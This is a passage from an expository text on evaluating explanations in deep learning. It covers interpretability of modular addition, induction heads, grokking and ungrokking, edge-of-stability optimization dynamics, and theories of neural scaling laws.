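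It does not fully answer why the algorithm took so long to form. Nanda and colleagues suggest that weight decay favours whichever solution reaches a given training loss with smaller parameters. Memorizing needs larger parameters as the training set grows, while the algorithm costs the same however many examples there are. This fits their experiments. Without weight decay or some other regularization, the network never grokked, and with 60% or more of the table it generalized immediately. These interventions confirm that regularization and the amount of data affect the delay, but they don't show why it lasted about 8,000 steps rather than 800. Nanda and colleagues call the evidence for their fuller account "only suggestive" and say they have no general way to predict when the change will come. (*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) develops a similar idea into a theory that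 makes predictions.)

The two progress measures also depend on hindsight, because the researchers took the five frequencies from the finished network. They mention a version of the excluded loss that avoids this by checking all 56 frequencies and taking the largest value.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) presents this case as evidence that interpretability can reveal how networks learn, as well as how they work once trained. Interpretability does reveal the sequence of events here, but the ten directions explain addition much better than the delay. Simon and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they compare interpretability to biology and the mathematical study of training to physics, and they expect each to help the other.

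### Similar networks, different algorithms

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that a small change in design produced a different algorithm for the same task, this time modulo 59. Zhong and colleagues call the algorithm above the Clock. They trained a transformer with constant attention weights, so that it couldn't use attention to multiply. It used another algorithm, which they call the Pizza.

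The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but then averages the two points. On the 12-hour clock, 9 and 5 have the same sum modulo 12 as 0 and 2. The midpoint of the first pair lies in the direction of 7, and the midpoint of the second lies in the opposite direction, towards 1. All pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so finding the line gives the sum. Finding it takes absolute values instead of multiplication, and ReLU neurons can compute absolute values easily.

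The weakness of the Pizza is that opposite numbers, such as 9 and 3, have their midpoint at the centre, which is on every line. Its score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The Clock's score is just the second factor. For 9 and 5, the first factor is 0.5, and for opposite numbers it is zero.

When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the network with constant attention, its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the Pizza implies. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores, but the Clock formula accounted for about 75%, even though this network does not use the Clock.

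A fairly good fit is therefore weak evidence for a mechanism unless someone has tried an alternative. Some of the evidence for the Clock can't distinguish it from the Pizza, because both algorithms use circles with a few frequencies and removing those frequencies would ruin either. The fit along the ten directions does help distinguish them. In an ideal Pizza network, the cosine of the summed angle would account for about 8/π², or 81%, of the variation along those directions, because the extra factor changes from pair to pair. Nanda and colleagues measured 93 to 98%, so their main network probably uses the Clock. It is less clear whether the network they trained on 80% of the table does.

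Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between none and normal. The networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock at a fairly sharp point, and wider networks switched at stronger attention. Most networks fitted neither algorithm cleanly. Of the networks that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer had embeddings close enough to circles to meet a strict cutoff, and only 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers did. So a claim about "how transformers add" is too broad, and a researcher should say which networks the mechanism was found in.

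A mechanism can also be hard to see because researchers describe the network in the wrong terms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines multiplication modulo a prime, where earlier analyses had found a confusing mixture of all frequencies. The mixture disappears when the numbers are ordered as successive powers of one number. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which covers every number from 1 to 6. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplication therefore becomes addition of exponents, and the network does this addition on circles. Division would become subtraction, so the network that Power and colleagues trained on division modulo 97 might work in a similar way, but no one has yet shown this.

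### Induction heads and in-context learning

Addition is unusually easy to analyse because it has a small table of inputs and exact answers. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) made a much more ambitious claim about language models. They proposed that one mechanism might account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use the text it has just read to predict what comes next, without any change to its parameters.

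The mechanism has two attention heads in different layers. Suppose each word is one token, and a story that has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" now reaches "Mrs" again. The head in the earlier layer has added to each token information about the token before it, so the earlier "Dursley" now includes the information that it came after "Mrs". The head in the later layer, called the induction head, matches the current "Mrs" with that information and makes "Dursley" more likely as the next word. This works for any pair of tokens, so Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing whether they continue repeated sequences of random tokens.

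They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, and studied 34 models. They gave six lines of evidence:

- Induction heads and in-context learning appear together during training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The difference in loss rises from under 0.15 to about 0.4, which means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times the probability, on a geometric average.
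- One-layer models cannot normally form the two-head circuit and barely learn in context. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a head could also use information from the previous token, one-layer models did learn in context, and deeper models did so earlier.
- Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all of it came from these heads.
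- In a 40-layer model, some heads that copy random sequences also match words between English, French and German, or find earlier examples of the same category.
- In small attention-only models, the researchers could read the mechanism from the parameters. The same design could match similar tokens instead of identical ones.
- The measurements look alike in small and large models, so the simplest guess is that the mechanism is the same.

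Olsson and colleagues were unusually clear about how far this evidence goes. Their own rating of the strongest evidence for each claim is:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with neuron layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

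"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" has no ablations for its full-scale models, and only 15 training snapshots for the large ones. It also gives a rival explanation, that a model may learn to combine its layers around the time induction heads form, which would produce them and other useful mechanisms together.

As with addition, how training produces the mechanism is a separate question. Neither head seems useful without the other, so it's not obvious why gradient descent would begin to build either. Nanda and colleagues trained networks on random tokens with one repeated stretch, where knowing the previous token has no value by itself, and the pair formed anyway. They suspect that a head that draws equally on all earlier tokens supplies a faint version of the needed trace, which training can then strengthen. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel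 and colleagues (2025) studied a minimal task with a modified transformer. They proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the parameter space, and found in experiments that only three of these account for the induction head. The time the head takes to form grows with the square of the context length.

### Later tests of the claim about in-context learning

The main challenge to the induction-head explanation of in-context learning comes from function vector heads. Given examples such as "hot, cold" and "tall, short", these heads produce activations that represent the task, which here is giving the opposite. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found little overlap between induction heads and function vector heads, although each kind scores relatively high on the test for the other. To separate their effects, they removed the top function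 vector heads that were not among the top 2% for induction, and vice versa. They concluded that function vector heads drive in-context learning.

This disagreement is partly about what is being explained. "In-context learning" can mean doing a task after a few examples, or it can mean predicting later tokens better than earlier ones, which is what Olsson and colleagues measured. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) tests both in a standard model, a model that gains layers during training, and a model that reuses layers. In all three, removing function vector heads harmed tasks with a few examples more than removing induction heads did. The harm to token prediction from removing induction heads grew with position, and in two of the models it eventually exceeded the harm from removing function vector heads. Both kinds of head seem to matter, and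 which matters more depends on the measure.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) divides induction heads further. Some copy individual tokens, while others copy whole words or concepts and also help translate words. When Feucht and colleagues removed the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. A test that checked only for exact repetition would have missed this remaining ability.

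The causal evidence now covers somewhat larger models, at least on artificial tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on synthetic sequences, whereas removing the same number of other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance, so something else also contributed to its performance.

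Attention heads also don't work alone. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) describes removing the strongest induction head from small open models, and separately removing the layer of neurons at the same depth. In the smallest Pythia model, removing the head lowered the score on a copying task by 1.41, and removing the neurons lowered it by 2.16. Across eight models, those with stronger induction heads tended to be better at in-context learning, but the correlation was not statistically significant.

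All these experiments remove heads from trained models. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) instead suppresses copying throughout training by excluding from the loss the tokens that an induction head could predict. This is a better test of whether models need copying to learn other skills, because a trained model may depend on a part even if it could have learned the same skills without it.

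Induction heads are well supported as a mechanism for copying, and they clearly help models use earlier text. Researchers have not established the stronger claim that these heads account for most in-context learning in large models, and that claim now looks doubtful for tasks learned from a few examples.

### When several mechanisms fit the same network

Zhong and colleagues found different algorithms in different networks, but a deeper objection is that one network can support several explanations that all pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on logical functions and listed every candidate explanation. They found that several sets of parts could reproduce the same behaviour, one set could have several interpretations, and different algorithms could match the same network.

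Two different explanations can fit the same mechanism. Take a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Neuron A is 1 when at least one input is 1, neuron B is 1 when both are, and the output is A − B. One analyst says that the network computes "either, but not both". Another says that it counts the inputs that are 1, since A + B is that count, and outputs 1 if the count is odd. Both analysts describe every neuron correctly, and both predict the same result if we remove A or B.

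In this case the analysts disagree about a description, and nothing in the network favors one choice over the other. Other disagreements are more serious. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks combine rearrangements of several objects by representing each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplying the matrices. Stander and colleagues proposed instead that the networks sort rearrangements into families. In a later paper on choosing between explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that both looked like valid explanations of the same model, even though their mechanisms were inconsistent.

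Méloux and colleagues themselves consider the reply that we may not need a unique explanation. If two accounts both let an engineer predict and change what a network does, the engineer can use either. That seems right for engineering, but it doesn't support a claim to have found *the* mechanism.

A better reply to the objection that two explanations fit equally well is to look for an intervention on which they disagree. The Clock and the Pizza give the same answers on most sums, but they make different predictions about opposite numbers when only one circle remains. Two explanations can pass all the tests tried so far without being equivalent. If they agree on every possible intervention, the objection still holds, but the choice between them matters much less.

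We may be able to describe two different mechanisms as versions of a more general one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues this for modular addition, where earlier work had found different circuits when the architecture and training settings changed. Two networks can carry out the same abstract algorithm differently, so whether they have the same mechanism depends on the level of detail at which we compare them.

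### Criteria for choosing an explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, first ask whether an explanation is valid as mechanistic interpretability, and then which valid explanation is best. They set four conditions for validity, and the Clock account of the addition network does well on all of them:

| Condition | Meaning | The Clock account of addition |
|---|---|---|
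| Model-level | It concerns the network itself, not the system around it | It concerns one trained transformer |
| Ontic | It refers to things that really exist in the network | The ten directions are in the activations, and removing them ruins the answers |
| Causal-mechanistic | It gives a step-by-step causal chain, not just a correlation or a general law | It goes from embeddings to products to scores, though some neurons don't fit |
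| Falsifiable | It makes predictions that could fail | It did fail for the network with constant attention |

The explanation is less successful if the phenomenon is grokking instead of addition. The three phases give an order of events, and the experiments show that weight decay matters, but the causal chain from weight decay to a delay of that length has gaps. The third condition would exclude many derivations that explain double descent, because they rely on general formulas and not on the parts of a particular network. That is reasonable for defining mechanistic interpretability, but it would be too narrow as a definition of explanation.

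Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank valid explanations by their "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They give most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness, and being hard to vary.

Simplicity can mean proposing few entities, having a short description, or being computable by a short program, and these measures can rank explanations differently. The Clock does well on all of them, since it summarises about 226,000 parameters in three steps and five frequencies. But simplicity depends on the language of the description. Multiplication, for example, looked complicated until someone described it with exponents. Preferring simplicity can also lead us to the wrong mechanism, as it would if we chose the Clock for the network with constant attention because the Clock is more familiar.

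An explanation is hard to vary if small changes make it worse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this as being at a local maximum of

log P(data | E) − k(E)

where E is the explanation, P(data | E) is the probability that it gives to the observations, and k(E) is its complexity. The first term rewards fit and the second penalizes complexity. For the network with constant attention, adding the Pizza's extra factor to the Clock makes the formula slightly more complex but raises its fit from 75% to 99%, so the Clock is easy to improve and the Pizza should win. For the main network of Nanda and colleagues, changing one of the five frequencies would spoil the fit, because the network has little or no structure at the others. Their account of the delay is much easier to vary. If the network had taken 80,000 steps to generalize, the same story about weight decay would have fitted just as well.

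At a local maximum, no small change improves the explanation, but a completely different one might still be better. The definition also requires an agreed measure of complexity, which researchers don't yet have for networks of any size.

Fruitfulness is essentially success at predicting new cases. The Clock's use of circles is somewhat fruitful, because the same idea, applied to exponents, also made sense of multiplication. But the mechanism found in a trained network isn't a very fruitful explanation of grokking until someone uses it to predict when a new network will generalize.

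## Judging an explanation by its predictions of new cases

Jeffares and van der Schaar made up a theory as a joke, based on the number of primes among a network's rounded parameters, and it fits their data very well. They tried it on a published set-up for double descent and on Power and colleagues' set-up for grokking, with ten random seeds. Computing the count doesn't require test labels. They also suggested a reason for the fit, that hidden arithmetic symmetries in the training data lead the network towards prime values.

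The real reason is the size of the parameters. The smallest prime is 2, so a parameter has to reach 1.5 before it rounds to a prime. Most parameters in the grokking network start between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of parameters in the layer. For a layer of 10,000 parameters, that range is −0.01 to 0.01, so they all round to zero. Primes appear only after some parameters have grown, and in these runs that growth happened at about the time test accuracy rose. In the double descent experiment, larger networks also have more parameters to count.

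The theory would probably fail on one new case, the addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied. That network's parameters shrank sharply just as it generalized, so a count that depends on parameter size should fall or stay near zero while test accuracy rises. Jeffares and van der Schaar conclude that we can't judge an explanation by how well it describes the data used to develop it. They add that parameter size, the true cause of the pattern, may not be a very useful explanation either.

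### When prediction counts for more than accommodation

People who train networks already test them on new cases when they use held-out data. Accommodation, or fitting an explanation to observations already in hand, resembles accuracy on the training data. Any five points at different values of x lie exactly on some curve of the form a + bx + cx² + dx³ + ex⁴, so a perfect fit to five points is no evidence that the underlying relationship has this form. If the curve fitted to those five points also passes through a sixth, that can be evidence.

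Jeffares and van der Schaar quote a related complaint by the philosopher Karl Popper that when an experiment disagrees with a theory, scientists sometimes add a hypothesis that restores agreement but has no testable consequences of its own.

Some philosophers doubt that prediction has any special value. Bayes' rule describes how a result should change our confidence in an explanation E:

new odds on E = old odds on E × P(result if E is true) / P(result if E is false)

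The formula does not include the date of the result. John Maynard Keynes, among others, concluded that it makes no difference in itself whether a hypothesis came before or after the evidence for it. Mercury's orbit supports his view. It turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory allows, and astronomers had known this for decades when Einstein derived the extra turning from general relativity in 1915. The result is still among the best evidence for general relativity, because the theory had no number that he could adjust to get the answer.

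Researchers who already know a result can usually adjust an explanation until it fits, so they would probably have achieved a fit even if the explanation were false. The fit therefore hardly changes the odds that the explanation is true. They can't adjust the explanation this way when they test it on a result they didn't know. Whether the explanation came before they knew the result is thus a rough guide to how much freedom they had to adjust it.

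A successful prediction can be weak evidence for an explanation. If the result had a 90% chance of happening even if the explanation were false, seeing it multiplies the odds that the explanation is true by at most about 1.1. If that chance was 5%, seeing the result can multiply the odds by up to 20. Judging a successful prediction therefore requires asking what rival explanations would have predicted.

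### Predicting that a network can lose what it has grokked

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, by Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), contains one of the clearest cases of novel prediction in this field. The paper uses "circuit" loosely for an internal mechanism that turns inputs into answers, and assumes that a network can contain both a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one.

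A network gives each possible answer a raw score, or logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. Once it answers every training example correctly, it can still lower its loss by making all its logits larger, which makes it more confident. Larger logits usually take larger parameters, and weight decay penalizes those. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small parameters. When two circuits fit the training data equally well, a network trained with weight decay should come to rely more on the efficient one.

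The circuit-efficiency explanation of grokking requires the generalizing circuit to be more efficient than the memorizing circuit but slower to learn. The network first memorizes the training data. As the generalizing circuit develops, strengthening it and weakening the memorizing circuit can reduce the network's total penalty, and test accuracy rises.

"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" first checks that these conditions are enough, using a simulation in which two lookup tables stand in for the circuits. The memorizing table needed parameters twice as large as the generalizing table to produce the same logits. Under the paper's assumptions, the best weight for a table of parameter size P is proportional to 1/P³, so the generalizing table should end up with eight times the weight. The simulation produced a grokking curve. When the generalizing table instead needed the larger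 parameters, the test loss never fell, and when both tables learned at the same speed, there was no delay. The paper uses this toy model only to check the conditions.

The predictions follow from how efficiency depends on the number of training examples, D. When an example is added to the training set, the best network for the larger set can't be more efficient than the best network for the original set, because it would have been the better choice for the original set too. If the original network already answers the new example correctly, it remains the best choice. A generalizing circuit therefore needs the same parameter size, P_gen, for any D. A memorizing circuit has to store nearly every new example, so the size it needs, P_mem(D), keeps growing.

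With a handful of examples, memorizing is presumably cheaper. With enough of them it becomes more expensive, so at some critical dataset size D_crit the two must cost the same:

α P_mem(D_crit)² / 2 = α P_gen² / 2

The weight decay strength α cancels. Suppose that memorizing adds 0.5 to the squared parameter size per example and that the general algorithm has a squared size of 600. The critical dataset size is then 1,200 examples for any nonzero weight decay.

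The argument led to four predictions:

- Memorizing takes larger parameters as the dataset grows, while generalizing does not.
- If a network that has grokked continues training on fewer than D_crit examples, it goes back to memorizing and its test accuracy collapses. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking.
- The strength of weight decay does not affect how much accuracy the network loses.
- Near D_crit, a network may generalize late but only partly, which they call semi-grokking.

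They tested these on addition modulo 113, the task that Nanda and colleagues had analysed. To study memorizing alone, they trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorized. To study generalizing alone, they used large training sets and kept networks in which over 95% of the size of the logits came from the known algorithm for addition. To produce equally large logits, the memorizing networks needed larger parameters as the dataset grew, but the generalizing networks did not. Results varied a lot between random seeds, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than some generalizing ones.

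To test for ungrokking, researchers trained a network on all 12,769 sums until it got every one right, then continued training it on only some of them. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the sums left out fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. The drop came at nearly the same subset size for every strength of weight decay. They repeated the experiment on nine other tasks from modular arithmetic and rearrangements of objects. Many of these networks also ungrokked, and for most tasks the strength of weight decay again barely affected the subset size at which accuracy dropped.

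Semi-grokking was harder to find because networks take extremely long to generalize from so few examples. Varma and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended semi-grokked, including one with 83% test accuracy. Other networks stayed at partial accuracy only temporarily. One trained on 1,532 examples reached about 55% accuracy after 8 million passes through its data, stayed there for 10 million more, and then generalized completely.

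This last prediction deserves less credit than the others. Varma and colleagues say that their theory doesn't strictly imply semi-grokking, because training near D_crit could also settle on one circuit or the other. Finding no semi-grokking in any run would therefore not have refuted the theory.

In the same experiments, networks that had ungrokked to about 70% accuracy had 800 to 1,000 training examples, but a network that semi-grokked to about 70% from a random start had about 2,000. This is a problem for the explanation, because the starting point shouldn't matter if D_crit depends only on the efficiency of the two circuits. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that D_crit is oversimplified, since the starting parameters and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

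### What rival accounts would have predicted

Networks often lose an old skill when researchers train them on something new, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Someone who knew only this might have expected some loss of accuracy. But forgetting usually involves new examples, and here the researchers only removed examples. Catastrophic forgetting also gives no reason to expect a sharp threshold that doesn't depend on weight decay.

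The toy theory of embeddings by Liu, Kitouni and colleagues has a threshold in the amount of data. Training on less data than this doesn't pull the embeddings into a line, but it also doesn't push them off a line they have already formed. The theory alone therefore implies that a grokked network should keep generalizing when trained on the smaller dataset. *Omnigrok* doesn't imply ungrokking without some further assumption, because it attributes the delay in generalization to oversized parameters, which have already shrunk by the time a network has grokked.

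Two other accounts do better at predicting ungrokking. Beren Millidge proposed in 2022 that grokking comes from a random walk among solutions that fit the training data. More solutions fit a smaller dataset, so the walk could well leave the one that generalizes, but it is hard to see why this would happen at the same dataset size for every weight decay. In the proof by Lyu, Jin and colleagues, training ends near a solution with small parameters. If the solution with the smallest parameters for a reduced dataset is one that memorizes, their account would probably also imply ungrokking.

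Nanda and colleagues came closest to predicting ungrokking, because they had suggested that more training data increases the weight-decay penalty on memorizing but not on the general algorithm. A reader could have derived ungrokking from that, and Varma and colleagues acknowledge that this earlier account and one by Davies and colleagues have much the same ingredients as their own. The successful predictions support a family of explanations in which weight decay gradually selects the solution it penalizes less. They count strongly against accounts outside the family, but do little to show that Varma and colleagues' definition of efficiency is right.

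They also leave much of the original puzzle open. The theory assumes that the generalizing circuit is slower to learn, but Varma and colleagues list as unsolved both why this is so and why the delay grows so steeply as the dataset shrinks. The theory therefore explains well why the network generalized at all instead of staying with memorized answers, but explains poorly why this took a million steps rather than a thousand. Grokking can also happen without weight decay, though it is slower and harder to produce. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself then favours efficient circuits, though more weakly than weight decay does. This is a reasonable addition to the theory, but it needs its own test.

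A test further from arithmetic might use language models. Varma and colleagues suggest that efficiency also explains a result from Singh and colleagues, in which in-context learning fades during long training without weight decay but stays strong with it. Their reason is that induction heads are a general method. So far, this explanation only accommodates a known result. But if they are right, in-context learning should fade even with weight decay when the dataset is small enough, and researchers could test that prediction.

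### The edge of stability

An explanation can predict new kinds of behaviour, such as ungrokking, or new quantities. Research on how gradient descent moves has gone furthest in predicting quantities.

Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It measures how strongly the loss curves in the direction where it curves most. In the simplest case there is one parameter x and the loss is

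L(x) = ½Sx²

The slope is Sx, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

x(t+1) = x(t) − ηSx(t) = (1 − ηS) x(t)

Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηS. Training reaches the minimum only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires S < 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200. Starting from x = 1:

| Sharpness | Factor per step | x after 1 step | After 2 steps | After 10 steps |
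|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| 200 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 210 | −1.1 | −1.1 | 1.21 | 2.6 |

Above the threshold, x jumps from side to side in ever larger steps. In 2021 a team led by Jeremy Cohen reported that successful training usually doesn't stay below this threshold. When they trained neural networks with gradient descent, using all the training data at every step, the sharpness tended to rise until it reached 2/η and then hovered there. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling in the long run. They called this regime the edge of stability and pointed out that existing theory couldn't explain why training didn't diverge.

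Damian and colleagues later supplied the missing piece, which Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, summarize. Suppose the parameters oscillate around a point w, and are currently a distance x from it in the sharpest direction u. The slope of the loss there is approximately

∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S

The first term is the ordinary slope at w. The second changes sign whenever x does and causes the oscillation. The third contains x², so it has the same sign whether x is positive or negative and does not cancel. Because gradient descent moves against the slope, this term moves the parameters towards lower sharpness. The usual analysis stops after the second term and misses this effect.

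A valley that narrows in one direction shows how it works. Take

L(x, y) = ½yx² − 2y

At the bottom of the valley, where x = 0, its sharpness is y. The term −2y stands in for whatever makes sharpness rise during training. With η = 0.01, each step changes y by

−0.01 × (x²/2 − 2)

While x is near zero, y rises by 0.02 per step. When y passes 200, x starts to jump back and forth across zero in growing swings. Once the size of x passes 2, x²/2 exceeds 2 and y begins to fall. When y drops below 200, the swings shrink again. The two effects balance at y = 200, with x alternating between 2 and −2. Damian and colleagues call this feedback self-stabilization.

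### Calculating the path through the oscillations

Self-stabilization explains why the sharpness turns back at the threshold, but it is difficult to calculate each jump, especially when the network oscillates in several directions at once. Cohen and colleagues calculate the average path instead. When they average the slope over the oscillation, the alternating term disappears and the term in x² stays. This gives a smooth path, which they call a central flow:

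dw/dt = −η [∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

Here σ² is the average of x², and it is unknown. To find it, they require the sharpness to stay exactly at 2/η once it gets there, which is possible for only one value:

σ² = 2 ⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / |∇S|²

The numerator measures how fast ordinary training would raise the sharpness. For the valley above, the formula gives σ² = 4, which matches the balance at ±2.

Cohen and colleagues took the cap on sharpness at 2/η from observation, so a real network's sharpness staying near 2/η is no evidence for the central flow. But they did not assume the size of the oscillations, the long-term path of the parameters or the average training loss. The flow gives all of these without fitted constants, so they can count as successful predictions if they match real training. For example, with one oscillating direction, the average loss should exceed the loss on the smooth path by σ²/η.

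They ran gradient descent and the flow from the same starting parameters on six kinds of network. Three were image classifiers (a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer) trained on part of CIFAR-10. The other three were sequence models (an LSTM, a transformer and a Mamba model) trained to sort. In one run with the vision transformer and a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached 200 around step 2,900, and the curvature along a second direction reached 200 around step 3,600. The flow tracked the variance of the oscillation in each direction, even when the individual jumps looked erratic. Across the experiments, the flow generally stayed close to the real parameters, while ordinary gradient flow, which leaves out the oscillations, moved much further away.

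They also derived central flows for other optimizers, including RMSProp, which adjusts the step size of each parameter. The tendency to avoid sharp regions slows training for plain gradient descent. For RMSProp, their analysis suggested that this tendency should speed training up, because the method can take larger steps where the loss curves less. When they switched off this tendency in the flow, the flow entered sharper regions, took smaller steps and reduced the loss more slowly. The experiment changed the flow rather than RMSProp, so its result applies to RMSProp only to the extent that the flow matches the real optimizer. That match was somewhat worse than for gradient descent.

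Cohen and colleagues report that the approximation is less accurate at higher learning rates, in networks with components that aren't smooth, such as ReLU, and after very large spikes. It also tends to be less accurate for the usual classification loss than for squared error. At very high learning rates, real training sometimes diverges, but the flow never does. They tested only small networks and used all the training data at every step, whereas in practice each step uses a random batch.

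The flow is also impractical for predicting how a training run will end without doing the training. Following it requires repeatedly calculating the slope of the real loss, its largest curvatures and how these change, which takes so much computation that Cohen and colleagues kept to small networks and datasets. The close match instead supports the causal claim that the oscillations affect the long-term path only through their average size.

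### Refinements and a missing explanation

Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, removes the assumption that the sharpness stays at 2/η. Edge Flow consists of equations for the centre of the oscillation, its direction, and its size x. The equation for size is

dx/dt = (S − 2/η) x

The oscillation therefore grows when the sharpness is above 2/η and shrinks when it is below. Its size also affects the centre, which moves with the average of the slopes at the two ends of the oscillation. As a result, the sharpness settles around 2/η. The edge of stability follows from this model instead of being built into it, which makes the model a better explanation than the other one, even where the two give similar curves.

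The model also captures how the sharpness overshoots the threshold when it first gets there and then oscillates with decreasing strength, which the central flow averages out. Marion attributes the loss spikes at this stage to the time the oscillation takes to grow from almost nothing. Starting with a larger oscillation should therefore make stabilization faster, and he proposes this as a remedy in an algorithm based on Edge Flow.

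In another model, rod flow, two successive positions of the network form the ends of a rod, and the equations describe its midpoint and length. Marion criticized the original version for failing to capture self-stabilization when it begins. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, correct the equations and show that rod flow and the central flow come from the same function of two positions w and v:

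A(w, v) = L(w) + L(v) − |w − v|²/(2η)

If changing w slightly makes no difference to A, then v = w − η∇L(w), so one step of gradient descent leads from w to v. If changing v slightly makes no difference either, the next step leads back to w. Both conditions therefore hold only where training stops or alternates between two points. Regis and Chewi show that the central flow is rod flow averaged over a longer time. They also use A to derive both flows for methods with momentum, including Adam, which is much closer to everyday practice than plain gradient descent. They report that these flows track real training runs.

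We have a good answer to why the sharpness stops near 2/η, but none of these models explains why it rises in the first place. If the loss were exactly quadratic, its sharpness would never change. Cohen and colleagues say that the rise, called progressive sharpening, has no theoretical explanation. Their formula for σ² depends on the rate of the rise, which they measure on the network itself.

### Forecasts without an explanation

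Simon and colleagues put the edge of stability in the same group as neural scaling laws. They call both simple empirical laws and compare them with laws in physics such as Kepler's and Boyle's. A scaling law describes how loss falls as models, datasets or computing budgets grow. For the number of parameters N, it often has the form used earlier for emergent abilities:

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

Researchers train several small models, fit the three constants, and calculate the loss of a much larger model before building it. Simon and colleagues note that such laws already guide how people divide a computing budget. The laws predict new cases, often with a lot of money at stake, but they don't explain why the loss follows this curve or why α has its value.

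Kepler's law shows what an explanation would add to an observed pattern. Kepler found from observations that the square of a planet's year T is proportional to the cube of its distance r from the sun. Newton could derive the exponent from the inverse-square law of gravity, which one can check separately. On a circular orbit, the acceleration due to gravity, k/r², must equal 4π²r/T², so T² = 4π²r³/k. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, T² would be proportional to r⁴ instead.

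Small differences in the exponent α matter a great deal. Halving the part of the loss that size can remove takes 2^(1/α) times as many parameters, which is 1,024 times as many if α is 0.10 but about 320 times as many if α is 0.12. Any theory of scaling should therefore be tested on whether it predicts the exponent before anyone fits the curve.

One proposal is that the exponent depends on the dimension of the data. If D examples lie on a d-dimensional surface within the space of possible inputs, the distance from a new input to its nearest neighbour shrinks like D^(−1/d). If the error is proportional to this distance, the squared error falls like D^(−2/d), so 20-dimensional data would give an exponent of 0.1. With a smoother target, a better method of interpolating between examples could double the exponent. But a researcher can choose d afterwards to fit almost any exponent. The prediction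 can fail only if someone measures d independently and specifies the target's smoothness in advance.

Michaud and colleagues (2023) proposed instead that a network learns many separate skills, and that larger networks learn more of them. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with frequency proportional to k^(−1−α). If a network learns the n most common skills, the total frequency of those it lacks is roughly proportional to n^(−α). If n is proportional to the number of parameters, this gives the scaling law. But this account gets the exponent α in the loss curve by assuming it in the skill frequencies, and nobody has a complete list of skills for a language model.

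Even so, the idea has a testable consequence. If a network must see a skill some fixed number of times to learn it, D examples are enough to learn a number of skills proportional to D^(1/(1+α)), where α is the exponent for model size. The exponent for data is then α/(1 + α), so an exponent of 0.5 for model size would imply one of 0.33 for data. The theory doesn't fix either exponent, but measuring one would let researchers predict the other.

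In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Yizhou Liu and colleagues predict how loss falls with width from the way features share dimensions. If a network places many features in random directions in a layer of width m, the squared overlap between two of them averages 1/m. The overlap is the component of one unit vector along the other, and the squares of a unit vector's m components add up to 1, so each averages 1/m. If most of the loss that a larger network can remove comes from these overlaps, that loss should fall in proportion to 1/m. The predicted exponent for width is then 1, with no parameters to fit.

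This proposal is the boldest because the geometry alone gives the exponent. Liu and colleagues report that openly available language models have exponents close to the predicted one. But the prediction holds only when the network represents far more features than it has dimensions. Under weak superposition, the exponent depends on how common the features are, which raises the same problem as the list of skills. Turning 1/m into a law for the total number of parameters also requires knowing how width and depth grow together.

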